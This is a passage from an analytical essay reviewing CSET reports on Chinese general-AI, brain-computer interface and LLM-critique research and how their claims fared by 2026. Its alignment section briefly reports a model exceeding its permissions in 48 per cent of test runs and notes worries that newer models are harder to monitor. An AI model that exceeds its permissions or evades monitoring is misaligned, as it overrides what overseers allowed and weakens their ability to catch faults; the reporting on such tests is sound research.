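8. Judge the state of the field and where it is heading.

For the first step, the team sorted the weaknesses of existing AI into a dozen categories, including memory, perception, common-sense reasoning and learning from few examples. The early searches returned about 500 documents. After several more rounds of searching and pruning, the collection had 850.

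The fifth step was difficult because many Chinese characters share one spelling in the Latin alphabet, and English-language journals often shorten given names to initials. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, can appear as "Zhu, S.", which could refer to many people. Even with Hannas, who has written a book on Asian writing systems, the team could not establish the Chinese characters in the names of 30 per cent of first authors on English-language papers.

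Searching for further papers by every author would have taken too long, so the team used a points system to decide whose names to search:

score = 2E + J + F + C + D

Each letter is 1 if the paper meets a condition and 0 if not. E means that the subject matter expert, the scientist who judged relevance and significance, considered the paper significant. J stands for a journal in the top half of the rankings, and F for funding from a national ministry or one of two national science funds. C and D stand for citations and downloads in the top half, adjusted for the year of publication. A paper needed 3 points, so it had to meet one of the other four conditions if the expert considered it significant, and three of them if not.

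The expert's opinion counted for more than its 2 points suggest. If a paper had a 50 per cent chance of meeting each of the other four conditions, independently of the others, it would pass 94 per cent of the time with the expert's approval (15 of the 16 possible combinations) and 31 per cent of the time without it (5 of 16). This is only a rough estimate of the expert's influence, because the conditions are not independent: papers in good journals also attract more readers and citations. The rule applied only to the search by author name, which added about 130 papers.

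The report does not name this expert. Riesenhuber is the obvious candidate because he is the only neuroscientist among the four authors, but the byline is the only evidence. Wang, who was the expert for the 2020 report, read the manuscript, and the text sometimes refers to "experts" in the plural.

### Four conclusions from 850 papers

The authors concluded first that China is actively researching general AI, because they had found papers in every one of their categories. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they had used those same categories to search and had set aside thousands of papers on subjects such as self-driving cars and face recognition. They acknowledged that the collection was never meant to represent Chinese AI research in general, so it cannot show what share of that research aims at general AI. They also did not run the same search on another country. Any large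 research community would probably fill all twelve categories. By this standard, Riesenhuber's own experiment on learning a concept from a few pictures would count as a step towards general AI. Only 61 papers discussed general AI itself rather than a specific problem. The evidence of intent comes mostly from the government's plan and the scientists' public statements, and the papers add evidence that the scientists are doing research that fits those statements.

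Second, the team concluded that the work has a broad base of talent. The 850 papers had more than 2,000 authors. Of the 1,760 Chinese authors the team recorded, only 245 appeared on more than one paper.

Third, the authors found that this research was most concentrated around Beijing, and credited five institutions there with 587 papers, or 70 per cent of the collection. That figure is probably too high, because it adds together the separate totals for Peking University (153), the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation (152), Tsinghua University (139), the academy's university (104) and Zhu's institute (39). A paper with authors from two of these institutions, or with one author who belongs to both, is counted twice. The Beijing institutions would still lead after a correction, but the size of their lead is uncertain.

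The authors judged that foreign contributions support the research but do not drive it. The totals for the ten foreign locations add up to 122 papers, about one in seven, and 66 of these had an American affiliation. But the team usually recorded only three authors per paper, so it could miss a foreign co-author in the middle of a long list. Counting co-authors also leaves out what scientists learned abroad before they returned. In the 2020 survey, 86 per cent of respondents had studied or worked outside China.

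CSET's authors listed further limits. States do not publish all their strategic research, and the team had no access to Chinese theses, which, judging by their titles, might have been more relevant than the journal articles. Outsiders can inspect the 850 papers but cannot reproduce the expert opinion used to select them. The authors added that modelling human cognition may not be the quickest or most likely path to general AI. Papers are also a much better record of scientists' aims than of their systems' performance, and the team did not test any systems.

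The report recommends a national programme to monitor foreign science through open sources, and contact with Chinese scientists on subjects such as AI safety. It also warns against unilateral restrictions on general AI and agreements that nobody can verify. Four people signed these recommendations, and nothing indicates which ones Riesenhuber shaped. Newsweek covered the report that September under the headline "China Aims To Replicate Human Brain in Bid To Dominate Global AI", although much of the research in the collection does not copy the brain.

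### The 2024 report on brain-computer interfaces

The team had set aside most papers on BCIs for a separate study, which Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2024) produced with the Department of War Studies at King's College London. *Bibliometric Analysis of China's Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research* covers the use of BCIs by healthy people, for instance to improve mental performance, rather than their medical use to help people with paralysis or other impairments. This time the report names its two subject matter experts, Wang and Riesenhuber.

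The selection began with 1,562 papers from a keyword search. The two experts independently judged whether each paper showed a current or potential use of BCIs for "cognitive enhancement beyond restoring lost functionality". Later rounds started from the papers they had accepted.

| Stage | Candidates | Kept | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 1,562 | 106 | 106 |
| Papers gathered separately | – | 35 | 141 |
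| Other papers by key authors and co-authors | 473 | 370 | 511 |
| Further co-authors and cited works | 244 | 173 | 684 |
| Chinese-language papers by the 30 most prominent authors | – | 25 | 709 |
| Final review by the experts | 709 | 663 | 663 |

At most 106 of the final 663 papers, or 16 per cent, came from the original 1,562 found by keyword search. The authors noted that the experts had rejected 93 per cent of papers in the first round but only 22 per cent in the second, which suggests that following authors finds relevant work far better than searching by keyword. Part of the difference, though, comes from a looser rule. In the first round a paper needed both experts' approval, while in the second it was kept if either approved it, and 109 papers were kept with only one expert's approval.

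Following authors also means that the report's rankings of leading scientists and institutions partly reflect where the search began. It started partly from 48 scientists whom CSET already knew, and it favoured people who publish with them. In a reassuring outside check, all 15 working scientists who received a Chinese award for BCI research in 2023 had papers in the collection, 13 of them in a prominent position among the authors.

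The team also examined 114 relevant patents. EEG, which records from the scalp, was by far the most common technique in the papers, and a surprising number of the papers dealt with detecting emotions. About 84 per cent of the papers came from Chinese institutions alone. Hannas and colleagues judged that China's non-invasive research was comparable with that of other scientifically advanced countries, and that its invasive research, which places devices inside the skull, was approaching world standards.

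The summary goes further and states that this work positions China to achieve a "merger of human and machine intelligence", which does not follow from a count of papers on fatigue detection and electrodes. The authors also cited Chinese guidelines of February 2024 as support, which they read as stating unambiguously that cognitive enhancement is a goal. But the passages they quoted only divide BCI research into five types and define one of them as augmentation.

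### Riesenhuber's signed assessment

Wang and Riesenhuber each wrote a signed appraisal for the report. Riesenhuber's is his clearest individual contribution to the CSET studies, and in it he does not predict a merger. He begins with the trade-off between EEG, which needs no surgery but gives only a coarse picture of brain activity, and devices inside the skull, which can record from and stimulate precisely chosen neurons.

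Riesenhuber estimated that conventional EEG interfaces convey a few bits, or perhaps tens of bits, per minute. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. In one such technique, squares on a screen flicker at different rates, and the rhythm of the user's brain activity reveals which square the user is looking at. A Tianjin University system has 216 squares, so choosing one conveys log₂ 216, or about 7.8 bits. Riesenhuber wrote that machine learning had raised the rate at least tenfold. The 2020 report gives the example of a Chinese system from 2017 that reached 6.3 bits per second, or 378 bits per minute. This is equivalent to about 49 error-free choices per minute from a grid of 216 squares.

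He argued that these rates are already high enough to read mental states such as attention, fatigue, deception or mood. A system that monitors a driver needs to report only "alert" or "tired", which is very little information but hard to get in other ways. He called emotion detection a "sweet spot" for healthy users, because many people want the information and a cheap EEG device can supply it. The argument is sound on data rates, but it does not establish how often such a system is right about a new person in an ordinary car or office. Riesenhuber listed transfer from one person to another as something better algorithms would still have to improve.

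Several Chinese papers describe systems for steering drones by EEG. He wrote that these were "gimmicks at this point", because a person with an ordinary hand controller does much better. The same reasoning applies to his judgement of fatigue detection, which does not require the fast stream of commands that flying a drone does.

He expected EEG in general to improve steadily, through better electrodes and algorithms and by combining brain signals with eye movements, skin responses, facial expressions and speech. He also expected more uses, citing patents for piano training, measuring personality traits and preventing carsickness.

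Riesenhuber's boldest forecast was that minimally invasive brain implants with high bandwidth were "highly likely" to be available in the near future. They would either carry data faster than a person's hands can or read and even change mental states. He based this forecast on Chinese research that covered every stage from materials to transmission. Chinese teams were developing systems similar to American "neuropixel" electrodes, which can record from more than a thousand channels at once. They were also working on flexible electrodes that move with the brain, recording chips, wireless circuits, machines to insert the implants, and complete implants that both record and stimulate. Wang was more cautious and wrote that many obstacles remained before invasive devices would be safe for people. Wang also recalled that Chinese schools had tested EEG devices to measure pupils' concentration, until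 criticism in the media ended the trials.

### The forecast in 2026

Two years later, the forecast has come true in part. As Riesenhuber expected, Chinese companies and hospitals have brought less invasive implants, and implants that both record and stimulate, from the laboratory to patients. By June 2026 China's medical regulator had approved five BCI-related products. One is the first semi-invasive implantable BCI that any country has approved. Another is a deep brain stimulator that records nearby electrical activity in real time and adjusts its stimulation accordingly. The other three are EEG systems for rehabilitation.

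Regulatory approval shows that a device is acceptable for treatment, but not that it has high bandwidth or can transmit data faster than a person using their hands. Semi-invasive devices stay outside the brain tissue, and according to the 2020 report, the signal improves the closer the electrodes are to the neurons. Use by healthy people is even further off. Of 134 BCI trials in China's clinical trial registry, 79 per cent use non-invasive systems, and the most common purpose is stroke rehabilitation. Riesenhuber did not give a date for his "near future" or say what data rate would count as high, so his forecast cannot be clearly proven wrong.

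Others also rate China's progress highly. Hannas told WIRED that Chinese BCI researchers were doing "state-of-the-art work", according to CSET's *China Has a Controversial Plan for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. Max Hodak, a former president of Elon Musk's BCI company Neuralink, said in June 2026 that China was "executing very competently" in medical research, according to Semafor's *A Sputnik moment*. Hodak now runs an American neurotechnology company and was arguing for lighter regulation at home, so he had a reason to stress the competition. The 2024 report deliberately left out military uses, but China Brief's *Brain-Computer Interface Systems, Qiyuan Lab, and the PRC's AI Push* describes substantial state investment for civilian and military purposes, including recruitment for BCI research at a Beijing laboratory under a major general.

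Riesenhuber has since emphasized manufacturing. He told WIRED, in remarks that 3DTested reproduces, that China is good at turning basic research into products, as it had done with solar panels and electric cars. He was commenting on a Chinese government plan with 17 measures for the BCI industry. Unlike solar panels and electric cars, implants have to keep working inside a living body for years, and their long-term stability remains one of the main obstacles to wider use.

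## The 2025 report on large language models and how its claims have fared

In January 2025, Hannas, Chang, Riesenhuber and Chou, who also wrote the 2023 report on cognitive AI, published *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, a study of what Chinese scientists think of LLMs. They doubt that LLMs alone can lead to general AI and warn that the United States relies on them too heavily. Unlike the 2024 report on BCIs, the study has no signed appraisals, so its claims belong to all four authors and none can be attributed to Riesenhuber alone.

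### The case against relying on one path

Hannas and three colleagues began by arguing that learning to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) gives an LLM statistics about which tokens occur together, but no explicit mechanism for reasoning. They saw no theoretical basis for many developers' hope that reasoning would emerge as models got better at prediction, and they cited research suggesting that earlier reports of sudden new abilities reflected how researchers had scored the tests.

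They made a similar argument about hallucinations, or invented facts. A neural network generalizes by filling the gaps between the examples it has seen. An LLM asked where a famous physicist was born may repeat something that appeared many times in its training text, but if the physicist is obscure, it may produce a plausible town by the same process. They contrasted this with the brain, which they said stores facts separately from such guesses. They also cited a finding that larger models were more likely to give wrong answers, and compared trying to fix such errors to a game of "whack-a-mole".

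The authors acknowledged the opposing view of Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize and a Turing Award for his work on neural networks. Hinton thinks that LLMs already reason, since prediction is a plausible account of how the brain learns, and he expects greater scale to solve some of the remaining problems. The authors also considered OpenAI's o1, a model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. They accepted that such methods improved results, but not that the methods supplied the missing "reasoning engine".

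Riesenhuber and his co-authors concluded from these doubts that China may gain an advantage if LLMs fall short, because it also funds other approaches, while Western companies that have put billions of dollars into a "monoculture" will have little to fall back on. They compared this to solar panels, where early decisions by the Chinese government led to an industry that now makes at least 75 per cent of the world's supply.

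The case for hedging assumes that LLMs have a fair chance of failing, that an alternative might work, and that a company could not change course quickly. The solar comparison is weaker, because solar panels already worked when China decided to make them cheaply, whereas nobody has shown that a brain-inspired system can reach general AI. In 2023 the same four authors warned that modelling human cognition might not be the quickest path there.

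### The Chinese critics and their papers

The scientists Hannas and colleagues quote disagree about how much is wrong with LLMs. Zhu Songchun founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence on the premise that LLMs are a dead end. He compared China's LLM achievements to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the Moon. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who builds networks that communicate in timed pulses as neurons do, believes that truly meaningful AI must mirror the structure of the brain and the way it evolved.

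Others would keep LLMs and add to them. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, thinks that making models larger "still has a long way to go" but will not guarantee general AI. He expects human-level AI to need models that act in the world. Huang Tiejun, founder and former director of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, thinks general AI will have to combine models trained on large amounts of data, embodied systems that learn by trial and error, and emulation of the brain. Xu Bo and Pu Muming of the Chinese Academy of Sciences suggest improving or replacing backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting a network's connections to reduce its errors, with learning rules closer to those of real neurons.

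Several of these critics also build LLMs. Tang founded the LLM company Zhipu and has designed several models, Huang's academy has developed its own, and Xu's institute works on both LLMs and brain-inspired AI. Their criticism is more credible because it does not serve their immediate interests, but it is also limited, since they think LLMs are insufficient yet useful enough to keep building. Zhu and Zeng reject the approach more completely, and both lead research groups devoted to an alternative.

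The four authors acknowledged that Western scientists such as François Chollet, then at Google, and the psychologist Gary Marcus had made much the same objections. The claimed difference between the countries is therefore about money and policy more than scientific opinion. In May 2023 Beijing's city government issued measures on general AI that included five items on technology. Four dealt with LLMs, and the fifth called for "new paths", including brain-inspired and embodied AI. In April 2024 the city's Haidian district, home to more than 90 companies developing large models, added a three-year plan for embodied AI. These documents show official support for other paths alongside LLMs, though the 2023 measures gave those paths much less space.

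To see whether research matched the public statements, Hannas and colleagues searched for papers from 2021 onwards that mentioned both LLMs and general AI and had mainly Chinese authors. They found 78, of which 35 came from CSET's collection of scholarly literature and 43 from the web. The lead analyst rejected 15 as off topic. An unnamed subject matter expert reviewed the remaining 63 and highlighted 24 as examples of work on problems that keep LLMs from becoming general.

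An expert who looks for examples of a kind of research can show that it exists, but not how common it is. The 24 papers are 38 per cent of the 63, but this figure is not a rate, because the report does not say what the other 39 contained. As in 2023, the authors ran no matching search on another country's papers.

Some of the 24 listed papers cover brain-inspired networks and agents that act in three-dimensional worlds. Others are about improving LLMs rather than replacing them, through more efficient fine-tuning, adaptation to specialist fields and better prompts. Zhu is an author of six of the papers, and his institute appears on ten. Nearly all of China's leading AI institutions are represented, so the interest extends beyond his circle, but his circle produced much of the evidence.

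### Values trained in or built in

Hannas and colleagues extended their criticism to alignment, the problem of making an AI system act as people intend. The usual method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Hannas and colleagues objected that this corrects undesirable answers with no guarantee that the correction will carry over to new questions. They cited a study in which the same LLM made widely different ethical choices when given the same dilemma in different languages. In their view, an LLM has no "moral engine", and "good" and "bad" are only words for it to predict.

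Zhu instead proposes a system driven by values from the start. It would set its own tasks as well as carry out tasks people give it, and its values would guide what it explored and learned. He distinguishes trust in a system's ability from recognition of its values, and regards shared values as the core of trust between people. His institute assesses general AI with the Tong Test, which therefore measures values as well as vision, language, movement and learning. These values range from a system's basic concern for itself to the values of a group.

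The four authors thought this plan would give an AI a motive to learn, replace unreliable guardrails with an internal requirement to behave well, and calm the Chinese leadership's fear that large models might undermine its rule. They also warned that an AI aligned with the Communist Party's values could reinforce state ideology, "potentially forever".

The warning is sound, but the report examines Zhu's proposal less critically than it examines LLMs. Built-in values also have to apply to situations the designers did not foresee, and a system that invents its own tasks will meet more such situations. The Tong Test can at best detect a failure. The report does not show that Zhu's approach generalizes better than human feedback does.

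The report recommends that government and other institutions support several approaches to general AI rather than LLMs alone, and that the United States monitor Chinese technical developments through open sources. The second recommendation repeats advice from 2023.

### Puzzles and proofs

Hannas and colleagues cited the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles devised by Chollet, to show how poorly AI handled unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and then apply it to a new grid. Like Riesenhuber's experiment with Joshua Rule, the puzzles test learning from very few examples. People solved 80 per cent on average, and the best AI systems about 30 per cent.

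That second figure was out of date by the time readers saw it, and the comparison was no longer true. On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) announced that OpenAI's o3 had solved 75.7 per cent of 100 private puzzles, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 partly on the public practice puzzles, which may have helped it. The CSET authors may have finished their text before the announcement.

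Scores have risen much further since. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on the original test in July 2026, according to ARC Prize (2026). The foundation had meanwhile introduced a harder version, ARC-AGI-2. The best commercial model solved 37.6 per cent of it in December 2025, according to ARC Prize (2025), and Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4 per cent seven months later.

ARC-AGI-3 places the player in a small game without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent in May 2026. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under ARC Prize's standard conditions, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. With OpenAI's own software, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9 per cent and,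 according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels.

The foundation does not call GPT-6 Astra general AI because the games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most of life. But the 2025 CSET report had used ARC as evidence that LLMs could not work out unfamiliar tasks from a few examples, and ARC no longer supports that claim.

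Their complaint about cost has held up better. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a human brain uses on one of these games would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity, while running GPT-6 Astra on the private set cost about $19,000. But prices fall quickly. The higher of o3's two scores cost $4,560 per puzzle in 2024, and a year later the leading model attempted the harder ARC-AGI-2 for $2.20 per puzzle.

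Open problems in mathematics are a more demanding test of reasoning, because a model cannot find the answers in its training text. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) covers the errors found in the first 24 hours. Three withdrawals out of 722 are weak evidence of the final error rate, because mathematicians had had only a day to check the manuscripts.

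TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems. It therefore made progress on roughly 9 per cent, an extraordinary rate for open problems. Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI described the release as "the beginning, not the completion". The release is still very hard to reconcile with the view that these systems only imitate reasoning they have read.

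### Are these still language models?

Hannas and colleagues could answer that the systems of 2026 are no longer the LLMs they criticized. Next-token prediction is now only the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In use, the model can try several lines of thought, run code and check its results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model's abilities to reinforcement learning as well as to the initial training.

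Chollet's analysis of o3 supports this reply. According to ARC Prize, the ARC score rose only from 0 per cent with GPT-3 to 5 per cent with GPT-4o over four years of larger models, and no amount of extra computing would have brought GPT-4 to o3's level. Chollet speculated that o3 searches through possible chains of reasoning and uses another model to judge them.

While playing ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for the objects in a game, their positions and its planned moves. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" because he had argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world. He also wrote that nobody outside OpenAI knows how robust the ability is or how the system works.

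Even reinforcement learning fits the 2025 report's argument, because the report listed it among the ideas that AI took from the brain. It also listed deep learning, which descends in part from models of the visual system, and credited the combination of the two with AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at the board game Go.

Given this reply, the narrower claim, that predicting text at ever larger scale would not have been enough, still holds, but the broader one does not. The report considered o1, counted it as an LLM, and judged that its reasoning steps left the underlying problem unsolved. Before the report came out, o1's successor, o3, passed the human average on the report's chosen test. As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, the improvement came from more training and more computing at the time of use, not from a separately designed reasoning engine.

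The 2025 report also warned that companies committed to LLMs might not be able to change direction in time. Those companies have since changed their methods within the same research programmes, while keeping the language model at the centre, which weakens this strategic argument. A later obstacle may still require an approach that only China has funded, but no such obstacle has appeared in the past two years.

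### Reliability and alignment in 2026

The argument about invented facts has fared better than the one about reasoning. A proof checker separates valid steps from invalid ones, but it is not part of the model and works only where someone can state the problem formally. Marcus expects current models to do best in such verifiable fields and worse on open-ended real-world tasks.

Some recent alignment results look good. OpenAI tested whether a model would exceed its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in practice, did so 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI designed the test in response to a known incident, so the result shows that developers can correct a fault they have identified. It does not address the 2025 report's doubt that such corrections carry over to faults nobody has looked for.

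Anthropic studied that question directly in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026), which compared older Claude models trained in several ways. Training on cases that resembled a test of fictional dilemmas improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits, much as one would expect from the 2025 report. But training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour on the same test to about zero, although those situations were very different from the ones in the test. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well.

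The experiment therefore contradicts the report's more pessimistic passages. Training can give an LLM something that works like a value and applies beyond its training examples, without the new architecture that Zhu considers necessary. The successful methods partly resemble his approach because they teach reasons and principles instead of correcting answers one by one.

However, experiments on older models do not show that such training is reliable. The report's more cautious claim, that a correction is not guaranteed to carry over to new questions, still holds. Marcus wrote that GPT-6 Astra appeared easier to align than earlier systems but harder to monitor, which would make any remaining faults harder to find.

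### Embodied AI and Riesenhuber's later remarks

The claim that China backs several paths has also held up. In *Embodied AI*, Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025) describe a belief in Beijing that dominance in AI will come from systems that operate on their own in the physical world. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, notes that embodied AI appeared in the government's 2025 work report, and lists economic growth, military power and a shortage of workers among the reasons for official interest, with general AI only as a possible benefit. The government could fund robots to address the shortage of workers without having concluded that LLMs are a dead end.

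CSET later published a separate report on embodied AI. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents robots, drones and vehicles as a route to general AI that China takes more seriously than the West does, and repeats the criticism that LLMs have trouble with abstraction and reasoning. According to the German Council on Foreign Relations' summary, it recommends closer monitoring and broader research, as before, but also that the United States and its allies benchmark China's claims. Benchmarking addresses a weakness of the earlier studies, which had tested no systems.

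Riesenhuber is not an author of the December 2025 report, which Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations wrote with Hannas, Chang and Chou. In June 2026, Riesenhuber said that current models cannot build on well-practised skills as the brain does. This criticism is narrower than the one he had signed in 2025, and high scores on puzzles do not show that it is wrong. GPT-6 Astra carries notes from one move of a game to the next, but this is different from the lasting change that weeks of sorting cars made in the brains of his laboratory's volunteers.
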